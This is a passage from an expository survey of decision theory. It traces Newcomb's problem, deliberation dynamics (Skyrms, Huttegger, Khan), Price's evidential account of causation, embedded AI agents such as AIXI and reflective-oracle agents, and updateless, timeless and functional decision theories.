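Skyrms tried to fill the gap in 1982 by modelling deliberation as a process. Let x be the agent's probability that she will end up taking both boxes. She works out which act is currently better under EDT, and x moves towards that act. This gives her news about the box, since a person who now expects to take one box has more reason to expect the million. She recalculates, x moves again, and so on. Which act is better depends only on the gap

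g = P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes)

Taking one box gains $1,000,000 × g through the correlation and gives up $1,000, so it is better whenever g is above 0.001.

If the conditional probabilities stay at 0.99 and 0.01, g stays at 0.98, x falls towards zero and she takes one box. But Eells expected her to learn about herself as she deliberated. Skyrms represented this by letting g shrink continuously to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, so that an agent who is sure what she will do learns nothing from doing it. His argument does not depend on a particular formula. For example, let g = 3.92x(1 − x), which gives 0.98 when she is undecided, and suppose she keeps halving x as long as one box is better.

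| Probability of taking both (x) | Gap (g) | Lead of one box over both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | $979,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.735 | $734,000 |
| 0.125 | 0.429 | $427,750 |
| after ten halvings: 0.00049 | 0.00191 | $913 |
| after eleven halvings: 0.00024 | 0.00096 | −$43 |

In the last row, taking both boxes has become better, so x must rise again. If her steps are small enough, x settles at about 0.000255, where the two acts are equally good. She is then more than 99.9% sure that she will take one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With this formula, she becomes certain of taking both only if x starts above about 0.9997. From almost any other starting point, she ends up nearly certain that she will take one box, the act that CDT forbids.

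Eells answered that people feel some urgency to act. He argued that this urgency would end a deliberator's indecision and move her towards taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of the agent's preferences as EDT describes them, so Eells had in effect invented a new decision theory. Huttegger also objects that the agent in Skyrms's model stops thinking as soon as the two acts are tied, even though her act is still correlated with the contents of the box and so she may have more to learn about herself.

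He therefore lets the gap change independently of x. It shrinks as she deliberates, however sure she is of her act, and once closed it does not reopen. x still moves towards the better act. If x again starts at 0.5 and g at 0.98, and g halves in every round, one box remains better until the tenth halving. By then, if she has been halving x as well, she is over 99.9% sure that she will take one box. But g is now 0.00096, and taking both is ahead by $43. One round later it is ahead by $521, and its lead approaches $1,000 as the gap closes. So x stops falling and rises all the way to 1. Huttegger shows that any smooth process with these two tendencies ends with the agent certain that she will take both boxes, wherever she starts, apart from technical exceptions at the edges. When an act has probability zero, the ratio for its conditional probability is undefined, so he uses the values from nearby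 states.

Much of this result comes from the assumption that the gap closes, because once acts and states are independent, EDT and CDT use the same weights and cannot disagree. The model also shows that the starting point and the relative speed of the two changes do not matter, and that the gap need not close completely. With the usual prizes, however, self-knowledge must still reduce a gap of 0.98 to less than 0.001.

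Huttegger allows that an agent's act may remain correlated with the box if she believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. He describes an agent as acting with "integrity" if her choice depends only on her probabilities, her values and the decision rule she accepts as correct. If she has learned everything she can about these and the correlation remains, she must think that something else is influencing her. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only for someone who expects not to be fully effective as an agent. An agent who follows CDT would still take both boxes, but she too would have to admit that her reasons do not fully determine what she does. In his view, she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

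### Death in Damascus

Khan applies Huttegger's model to a case that Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978, in which CDT has trouble reaching a decision. In Khan's version, Tereza runs into Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book already lists the city where he will come for her, and he reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. She values survival at 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

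| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is 99% accurate, EDT assigns a value of 0.1 to staying and −0.9 to fleeing, so it recommends that Tereza stay and save the fare. Under CDT, her decision undermines itself, because the surer she is that she will stay, the more likely Death is to be in Damascus and the better fleeing looks.

The two acts have equal causal value when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45. If f is Tereza's probability of fleeing, then 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.45, so f is about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, which does not fit the payoffs.) Joyce and some other causal theorists think that deliberation should end at this mixture, and that Tereza could carry it out with a chance device if she had one. In this problem, CDT requires Tereza to assign probabilities to her own acts, which Spohn and Levi would disallow.

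Khan asks whether an EDT agent who deliberates as Huttegger describes would arrive at the causal theorist's mixture. Let r be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and t the probability that he is there if she flees. Under EDT, staying is worth 10r and fleeing is worth 9 − 10t, so they are equal when r + t = 0.9. Khan thinks it most plausible that, as Tereza comes to see her act as uninformative, r and t move towards each other by equal amounts and meet at their average. Their sum then never changes, so she ends at the causal theorist's mixture only if she starts there. If r starts at 0.01 and t at 0.99, both end at 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If t starts at 0.85 instead, both end at 0.43, staying is worth 4.3 and fleeing 4.7, and she becomes certain that she will flee.

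Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty because its two acts are tied when the *difference* between the conditional probabilities is 0.001, and a difference that shrinks to zero has to pass through that value. Khan allows that r and t might change in other ways, but EDT would then match the mixture only if the two processes ran at exactly the right relative speeds.

Oddly, Tereza ends up certain in the first example that she will stay, yet thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, although she began by thinking him 99% accurate. The simplest version of Huttegger's model has the same oddity, since the agent ends up sure that she will take both boxes while giving even odds that the million is there. He shows that she could instead conclude that the opaque box is empty, and taking both would still be $1,000 better. But if Tereza concludes from her decision to stay that Death is in Damascus,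 she will want to flee again. Self-knowledge reconciles the theories in Newcomb's problem partly because one act is better whatever the agent believes about what is in the opaque box.

### Causation as a deliberator's evidence

Eells and Huttegger try to make the agent's evidence match the causal facts. Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) instead explains causation in terms of evidence. He proposes that B causally depends on A just in case an expert agent, when working out the value of bringing A about, would give B a different probability on the supposition of A than without it. Causal beliefs then conveniently summarize what acts indicate from the chooser's standpoint. CDT and EDT therefore have to agree, and Price thinks they agree on taking one box in the classic Newcomb problem. If taking one box is evidence for the million from the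 chooser's point of view, then in his sense the contents depend causally on her choice, even though the predictor filled the box earlier.

He supports this with an analogy to chance. Lewis held that you should normally match your degrees of belief to the known chances, but may depart from them if you have direct news of the outcome, for example from a reliable crystal ball. Suppose a correct bet on a fair coin pays $100 for heads and $50 for tails, and a trustworthy source tells you that the coin lands tails on 99% of the occasions when you bet. The chances alone favor betting on heads. But given what the source told you, the expected value of betting on heads is $1 and that of betting on tails is $49.50, and Lewis's view of chance implies that you should bet on tails.

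Price then supposes that the opaque box will contain a million if a fair coin, tossed at midnight, lands tails. The coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of those who take both. The choice seems to have no effect on the coin, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. But the evidence for taking one box is of the kind that Lewis allowed to override chances, and Price thinks it should override ordinary causal beliefs too.

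Lewis set aside cases of foreknowledge and said he had no firm views about them. *Decision and foreknowledge* notes that other philosophers have since proposed theories that depart from orthodox CDT only when the chooser has foreknowledge. A causal theorist who adopts one of these theories can bet on tails in the coin game and still take both boxes from a predictor who has only studied her past.

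The smoking gene looks like a counterexample to Price's definition. If smoking is evidence that you have the gene, the definition seems to imply that you could cause yourself not to have it by refusing a cigarette. Price agrees that this would be idiotic, and answers with the tickle defence. He argues that a smoker who treats her choice as evidence about her genes is mistaken about probability, because her own beliefs and desires already give her that evidence. He also offers a test that both sides could accept, which is to assign people at random to follow the evidential policy and see whether they do better. People assigned to abstain would have the gene as often as anyone else, so their choice does not indicate their genes in the relevant sense. People assigned to take one box would still get rich if the predictor remained reliable about them.

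This answer makes Price's account depend on the tickle defence and its demands on self-knowledge. It also does not persuade a determined two-boxer, who will say that each of those rich people would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Price denies this, because on his view the million would not have been there. He allows his opponents to keep the ordinary notion of causation, on which the contents were already fixed, but says that a rational person should then follow the evidence instead of the causes, a claim that causal theorists reject.

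Defining causation in terms of a deliberator's evidence does not by itself favour taking one box, either. Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, builds on Price's work and holds that A causes B if and only if deciding on A for the sake of B, in a proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. Taking an umbrella causes you to stay dry because deciding to take it in order to stay dry is good evidence that you will. But Fernandes argues that the deliberation before a decision undermines any evidence the decision would otherwise give about the past. This seems to remove the dependence that Price finds between the choice and whether the box is already full.

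### When the predictor knows you better than you do

Lewis conceded that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is also hard for real people to follow, because they must identify and weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it does not answer Lewis's objection about partly rational people.

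It also leaves out Newcomb's problem as Neal states it. Neal requires that deliberating not change the chooser's estimate of the predictor's accuracy, so the gap stays at its original size and Huttegger's process never starts. Neal also reports that by 2011 Spohn had come to think the choice is in effect made before the prediction, because considering the question only reveals a view you already held. If so, a good enough predictor could know the result of your deliberation before you began it. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion.

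A predictor may know something about a chooser's act that she does not, even when only her own reasons will influence her choice. She may know all her beliefs, her desires and her decision rule without having worked out which act they lead to, and the predictor may already have done that calculation. She may work it out by the time she finishes deliberating, but then she also knows what she will do and has to treat the other act as one she will not perform. The screening off in Eells's argument therefore requires her to have thought through her reasons as well as to know them.

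Complete self-knowledge settles the dispute over Newcomb's problem for an agent who acts on nothing else. The dispute now concerns agents who know or control themselves less well. One part of it is better posed than before, because experiments could in principle measure how much the predictor knows that the chooser cannot find out. But the result would not tell the chooser which theory to follow. Suppose she has learned all she can about herself, and the probability that the $1,000,000 is there is still 0.2 higher given that she takes one box than given that she takes both. EDT then implies that she is $199,000 better off taking one box, while CDT implies that she is $1,000 better off taking both.

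## Artificial agents whose world model includes them, from 2000

Eells and Huttegger asked how further thought would affect a chooser's beliefs about herself. Computer scientists instead started with an ideal agent that has no beliefs about itself. When they tried to include this agent in its own world model, they had to specify what it believes about its acts and how it uses those beliefs.

### AIXI

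In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent called AIXI. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody could run it, but it serves as a mathematical standard for real learning programs. AIXI and its environment take turns. On turn t, the agent sends an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, made up of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ.

AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every program that could turn actions into percepts. Each program has a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program of 10 bits counts four times as much as one of 12. Up to a constant factor, the probability of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is:

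ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p that outputs e₁…eₘ when it receives a₁…aₘ

AIXI then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward up to some final turn m:

aₜ = argmaxₐₜ Σₑₜ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

You can read this formula from the right. For every possible course of events, AIXI works out the best action on the last turn. It uses those answers to find the best action on the turn before, and so on back to the present.

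The double bar in ξ marks the actions as inputs. AIXI assigns probabilities to percepts but not to its own actions, so it never treats an action as evidence about which program it faces. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, much as Demski and Garrabrant describe Alexei. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, applies Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction to AIXI.

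AIXI also cannot appear in any of the environments it considers. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and no general method can identify them all. You can therefore only approximate ξ from below, by running more programs for longer and adding their weights as outputs arrive. AIXI's environments are those whose probabilities a computer can approximate in this way. Its own choices are harder to compute because they depend on which of two values is larger. Suppose that after a million steps the estimates are 0.6 for going left and 0.5 for going right. Both can still rise, so the estimate for going right may overtake the other, and there is no general way to tell when to stop. AIXI's hypotheses can therefore include worlds with cruder predictors, but not worlds with an exact copy of itself.

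AIXI satisfies the separation assumption but can still choose as an evidential theorist does in Newcomb's problem. It deals only in inputs and outputs, and one very short program pays $1,000,000 after the input "one box" and $1,000 after the input "both". This program reproduces the payouts of a perfect predictor, although it describes a box that responds to the choice. In Lewis's terms it is the hypothesis "full only if you take one", which a causal theorist rules out, whereas AIXI rules out no program in advance. If AIXI played many rounds and tried both acts, this program would soon outweigh those that need a long list of which boxes were full. AIXI would then take one box, as CDT did when Everitt and colleagues merged the hidden states into one.

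Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed space-time embedded intelligence in 2012. As Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the proposal has several degrees of embedding, and in the most extreme one the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Finding the best agent of this kind requires comparing what happens after different strings of bits are written on the tape. The designer makes that comparison from outside the world, so there is still a separation, but it is now between the designer and the environment. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embedding, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful as an account of intelligence.

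### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole plan

Everitt and colleagues kept the agent's point of view and extended the causal graph from a single choice to a sequence of choices. A hidden state s now influences every action and percept, and each action and percept influences all later ones. The agent's model μ includes probabilities for its own actions. As in the single-choice case, every action must have a positive probability, but this must now hold for every hidden state and every history so far.

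EDT can be extended to this setting in two ways. When the agent asks what percept will come next, it can condition on the next action alone or on its whole policy for the rest of its life. If h is the history so far, a the next action and π the policy, the probability of the next percept e is:

EDT, next action: Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

EDT, whole policy: Σₛ μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π)

CDT: Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

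CDT has only one extension. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the next action gives the same probabilities for the next percept as intervening on all future actions, because an intervention gives no evidence about the hidden state. All three rules treat past actions as evidence and differ only in how they treat future actions.

A longer version of their parasite example separates the two forms of EDT. Half of all agents carry a parasite that will make them ill, at a cost of 10. A doctor can remove it for a fee of 4. An agent who skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and stroking it is worth 1. Among 1,000 agents who skip the doctor, the model predicts:

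| | Ill at once | Meet a kitten and stroke it | Meet a kitten and refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected (500) | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy (500) | 0 | 100 | 400 |

The 100 infected agents who meet a kitten fall ill afterwards, whether or not they stroke it.

The next-action agent sees the doctor. If it skipped the doctor, it would have a 40% chance of falling ill at once and a 60% chance of meeting a kitten. On meeting one, it would treat refraining as evidence that it is not infected, since only 20 of the 420 agents who refrain are infected, compared with 80 of the 180 who stroke. Refraining is worth −0.48 and stroking −3.44, so the agent would refrain. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.29, which is worse than the −4 from paying the doctor's fee.

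The whole-policy agent also conditions on what it would do later, so it considers only histories that fit the plan "skip the doctor and refrain". This keeps the 420 agents who meet a kitten and refrain. The model also gives a second move to the 400 agents who fall ill at once. The move affects nothing, but it has a 50% chance of matching the plan, so 200 of them remain. Of these 620 agents, 220 are infected, so the plan is worth −2,200/620, or −3.55. This is better than −4, so the agent stays away from the doctor.

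A CDT agent would stroke any kitten it met. If it skipped the doctor, it would expect, on average, −5 from illness and +0.6 from kittens, a total of −4.4, so it would pay the fee.

Everitt and colleagues explain that the whole-policy agent takes its readiness to refrain as a sign of health. But this result depends on giving an idle second move to those who fall ill at once. Without that move, all 400 of them would fit the plan, since they never get a chance to break it. The plan would then be worth −4,200/820, or −5.12, and the whole-policy agent would see the doctor too. The agent could instead condition on being disposed to refrain. If the same 20% of infected and 80% of healthy agents had this disposition whether or not they met a kitten, only one in five of those disposed to refrain would be infected, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. So treating a policy as evidence requires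 first defining what it means to have that policy.

In another example, an agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of EDT agent refuse, even though looking costs nothing. They know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents, so looking lowers the next-action value from $990,000 to $501,000. A CDT agent is indifferent, since it expects $501,000 either way. In a third example, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box, and it ends up with $700,000. An EDT agent declines, because it expects $990,000 without the contract.

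Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, CDT does worse in the Newcomb cases and EDT does worse in the parasite cases, so they think neither is the final answer. A two-boxer would reject the standard. More importantly for the present question, they prove that CDT and next-action EDT predict the next percept differently only because CDT weights each s by μ(s | h) and next-action EDT weights it by μ(s | h, a). These are the weights P(s) and P(s | a) from the single choice, now applied at every step. The dispute between CDT and EDT therefore remains when the agent's model includes its own actions, and a further dispute arises between two kinds of EDT.

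### Finding the agent in a world

Whoever draws a causal graph labels one node as the agent's action and another as its percept, but a purely physical description of a world has no such labels. An agent trying to learn which world it is in must therefore first find itself in each candidate world, a problem researchers call naturalized induction.

Suppose there are five equally likely worlds, each a grid of cells that changes by fixed rules. You see a red light. The first two worlds contain no agents, and in the third nobody sees a red light. The fourth and fifth each contain one agent who sees one, so you give each of these worlds a probability of one half. You can go left or right. The agent goes left in the fourth world and right in the fifth. If you suppose that you go left, only the fourth world fits your evidence, so EDT recommends going left if the fourth world is the better one. Your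 act changes nothing in either world, but you can only be in a world where the agent does what you do.

This reasoning assumes that you can tell which patterns of cells are agents and what they see. Both theories need a rule for this, and their recommendations can depend on it. Suppose two similar agents are in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button produces 1 unit of value and the second's destroys 50. You know that the first agent counts as you. If the two are almost sure to act alike, EDT recommends not pressing, because the total if both press is −49. CDT recommends pressing if the second agent merely resembles you. But if the second agent also counts as you, and you are equally likely to be either, pressing has an expected causal value of −24.5, so CDT also recommends not pressing. Neal's argument about the simulated chooser relies on the same effect.

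EDT's recommendation depends on the rule if the two rooms are in different possible worlds, only one of which is real. If the agent in the second world does not count as you, your evidence rules that world out, and both theories recommend pressing. If it does count as you, and the worlds are equally likely, the value of pressing is −24.5 under both theories, so both recommend not pressing.

This question comes before the choice between EDT and CDT. How it is answered can create or remove a disagreement between them, and neither theory answers it. It may have no objective answer, because it is unclear how to test whether a given physical process runs a given program.

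### Predicting actions along with percepts

The most direct way to put AIXI into its own model is to have it predict the whole series of actions and percepts, instead of treating the actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. When it considers an action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that made this action likely, so it follows a form of next-action EDT. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's own ξ as "explicitly causal".

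They then show how this kind of prediction can fail. In a very simple environment, where each percept just repeats the action before it, ordinary AIXI's predictor learns the rule. But for some series of actions, the joint predictor gives the resulting series of percepts a probability that shrinks towards zero. Such a series of actions must be too complex for any computer to produce. Joint AIXI is not computable either, so its actions lie outside its own hypotheses, but nobody knows whether it would ever choose such a series. Rescaling the predictor so that its probabilities add up to one removes the failure in deterministic environments, but whether it does so in environments that involve chance is an open question.

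Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that falls between the two theories. It includes every hypothesis about the joint series but updates the hypotheses' weights only by how well they predict percepts from actions. They describe it as giving some weight to both CDT and EDT while judging them by CDT's standards. An agent that models its own actions can therefore use the evidence in either way, or combine parts of both.

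A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Benja Fallenstein and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced reflective oracles in 2015. If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to this oracle, they can describe worlds that contain agents like AIXI. Wyeth uses a reflective oracle to build an agent that predicts its own actions and percepts together and then chooses by next-action EDT.

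This agent plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions instead of assuming that it will control them. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms corrupts its program and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that its plans fail there.

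The disadvantage is that such an agent may not trust itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent does almost as well as a perfect planner if it is nearly certain that it will keep choosing by its own rule. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

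Wyeth also compares this agent with one that keeps separate beliefs about its own policy and its environment. With a reflective oracle, the two agents' beliefs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Each agent can therefore learn about the boundary from experience. The first can learn that it is separate from its environment, and the second can approximately learn that it is not. But a constant factor can be enormous, and in a dilemma an agent faces only once, its initial beliefs may decide what it does.

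### Embedded agents that meet each other

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google extended this approach to several agents that predict one another. They call an agent's hypotheses universes. Each universe gives a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts, so it covers both the agent's policy and its environment, including any other agents there. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each of its own actions as well as each percept.

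Its beliefs about itself and about others can then be linked. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Meulemans and colleagues use: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Suppose the agent starts with these probabilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

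If the agent supposes that it cooperates, the other does so with probability 0.9, and cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it supposes that it defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.1, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues call a policy that is optimal under such conditional probabilities an embedded best response. With these payoffs, the agent cooperates whenever it is more than 75% sure that the other will act as it does.

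They measure the link by comparing the probability of a policy and an environment together with the product of their separate probabilities:

S = log( w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) )

Here π is the agent's policy, ν is its environment, and w gives the agent's prior probabilities. In the example, S for mutual cooperation is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. If all four cells held 0.25 instead, S would be zero everywhere, cooperating would be worth 1 and defecting 2, and the agent would defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove in general that when S is zero for every universe, an embedded agent behaves exactly like one that models only its environment. Including itself in its world model therefore changes what an agent does only if the agent also believes that its policy is connected with its environment.

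They offer two explanations for such a connection. Agents may have a common origin, as copies of one AI system do, or they may arrive separately at the same solution. A preference for simple hypotheses strengthens the case. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe one agent, it takes about 2,000 to describe two unrelated agents in a universe, but only slightly more than 1,000 to describe two copies. They prove that a prior of the kind AIXI uses, applied to whole universes, always links policy and environment to some degree. They also prove that linked beliefs predict at least as well on average as the unlinked beliefs derived from them. But that average is weighted by the linked beliefs, so the result assumes that similar agents are as common as the agent expects.

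A causal theorist can accept all of this, including the table, and still defect. She uses the prior probability that the other agent cooperates, 0.5, which makes defecting worth 1 more than cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues describe this option, in which one extracts a causal model from the agent's beliefs about universes by intervening on its actions, but they choose next-action EDT instead.

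Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for favouring EDT. The first is that EDT makes possible some forms of cooperation that CDT does not. Causal theorists such as Lewis never disputed this, but they judge each agent's act separately. The point favours EDT only if a decision rule should be judged by how pairs of agents who both follow it fare. The second reason is that EDT fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. This is a good reason for an engineer to study evidential agents, but it does not show which theory is rational. Meulemans and colleagues also think that reasoning from similarity is rational for embedded agents. Their mathematics shows what follows if an agent reasons this way, but an embedded agent could still refuse to.

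Experience might decide the matter, since Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if it gives the true universe some positive probability, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its beliefs. Adding the missing universe to the agent's hypotheses may change its best policy, and the added universe may then no longer be the true one. The hypotheses have to include the worlds produced by agents who reason with those same hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues show that this is possible with reflective oracles, and also with their own predictor, which they call a reflective universal inductor.

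When agents who satisfy the condition play repeated games, they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, including those about how its actions are connected with the others'. The idea draws on later work by Spohn, who had once denied that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for its own acts. Under further conditions, the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, in which their policies are best responses given the actual connections between them. Twins can cooperate in either kind of equilibrium.

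But convergence concerns only predictions about what actually happens. Suppose two agents cooperate in every round. Each may believe that if it had defected, the other would have defected too, which makes cooperation a best response. It could equally believe that the other would have cooperated anyway, in which case it should defect. Both beliefs predict the observed history perfectly. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating what would happen if an agent acted differently requires assumptions, so they avoid calling even the embedded equilibrium "objective".

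The agents could test the two beliefs by defecting now and then. Suppose each tosses a private coin to decide when to defect, and neither punishes the other for past defections. Because the coins are independent, each agent will usually see the other cooperate when it defects. It will learn that defecting does not make the other's defection more likely, and EDT will then recommend defection, as CDT did from the start. If both agents instead used the same series of random numbers, they would always defect together, and EDT would go on recommending cooperation. The experiment therefore measures the connection between the agents' coins rather than the connection between their deliberations, on which the argument for cooperating with a twin depends.

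## Choosing as an algorithm instead of a body, from 2009

An evidential agent cooperates with its twin because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate too. In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, a website about rationality, began to work out a different reason to cooperate. If two machines run the same program on the same input, they must give the same answer. An agent that identifies itself with the program, rather than with either machine, can regard itself as choosing for both.

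### A world that runs the agent's program

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines a program S that can read its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. If S returned Y instead of Z, any program that calls S with input X would receive Y, and so would any program that calls a logically equivalent routine with that input. Dai treats the physical world as another program, with S running inside it. S considers every program that might be its world, estimates how each would run for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" makes these estimates but leaves open how it would work.

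An ordinary agent uses its input to rule out possible worlds. Dai's agent skips this step, which is why his proposal became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), but it can still learn. In one of his examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white, and the agent must state the probability that the next ball drawn is red. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, the same as for an agent that updates. Worlds in which the first ball was white never call S with the input "red", so the answer to that input doesn't affect them.

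The two kinds of agent choose differently when an answer also matters in worlds that the input rules out. Vladimir Nesov introduced such a case, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor asks for your $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT both refuse now, although both would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

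Dai writes the case as a program in which the agent starts with $100. If S pays on heads, the agent ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 either way. So Dai's agent pays, even though it sees that the coin landed heads. The predictor need not be very accurate. If paying raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d, then on average it gains $5,000d and costs $50, so paying is worthwhile whenever d is above one percentage point.

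In February 2010, Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy instead of one output at a time. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms marked 1 and 2, and win a prize only if they give different answers. The copy in room 1 can't pick a good answer without knowing what the program would say in room 2, and the copy in room 2 has the same difficulty. The policy "say A in room 1 and B in room 2" solves the problem for both. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for the revised theory. For every policy f, the agent calculates

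EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a possible history of the worlds it cares about, M(f, E) is the weight of that history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best policy before looking at its input, and then does what that policy prescribes for the input it has received.

### Keeping a secret from Bob

Demski and Garrabrant explain the appeal of choosing as an algorithm with a card game. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He can't see Alice, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

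If Alice would show a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. If she never shows her card, he learns nothing and says the probability that it is high is one half.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card | $0 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Showing low cards only some of the time does not help. If she shows half of them, her average loss is about 33 cents. Before the deal, she should want to be someone who never shows her card. But once she holds a low card, showing it saves her 25 cents for certain. She should show it according to both CDT and EDT, but keep it hidden according to UDT.

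Demski and Garrabrant note that this game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The low card corresponds to heads. Alice gives up 25 cents when she holds it, but the same policy saves her 75 cents when the card is high.

CDT and EDT agree in both cases, so updatelessness is separate from the old dispute. However, it can remove their disagreement in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist who chooses her policy before the predictor examines her can cause the box to be full by choosing to take one box, so she agrees with the evidential theorist. The disagreement remains for twins who are already in separate rooms. Committing to cooperate has no effect on a twin who cannot observe the commitment, so CDT recommends committing to defect.

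### One node for every copy

A few days after Dai's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky outlined his timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). He argues that ordinary causal graphs leave out uncertainty about the results of calculations. Suppose one calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456, and you know the exact state of each. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, if you know all the causes of two events and neither causes the other, learning about one should tell you nothing more about the other. Yet if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will expect the same number on Venus, because both displays depend on a piece of arithmetic you were uncertain about. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the unknown result of the calculation, with an arrow to each display.

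Yudkowsky does the same for the agent's own decision. An agent using TDT first conditions on what it knows about the initial state of its decision procedure, then intervenes on the node for the procedure's output. This changes everything that depends on the output, including the predictions of anyone who has modelled the procedure. But the coin in counterfactual mugging does not depend on the output, so an agent that has already conditioned on heads has no reason to pay. Yudkowsky listed several problems that TDT left open, and thought Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with the updateless approach.

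Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, also argues that a causal theorist should recognise a difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the smoking lesion. His example is a gene that causes both fatal throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, although gum protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Before the predictor arrives, a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to take one box, but she would never bind herself to give up gum. A two-boxer can accept that this shows a difference before the prediction, but reply that the problems are alike afterwards, when she has to choose.

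Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017, combines the intervention from TDT with the updateless treatment of observations. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later set it out in a philosophy journal. Let x be what the agent has observed, P its probabilities, G its graph of what depends on what, and V the utility of the outcome. The three theories choose the act a that maximizes:

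EDT: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

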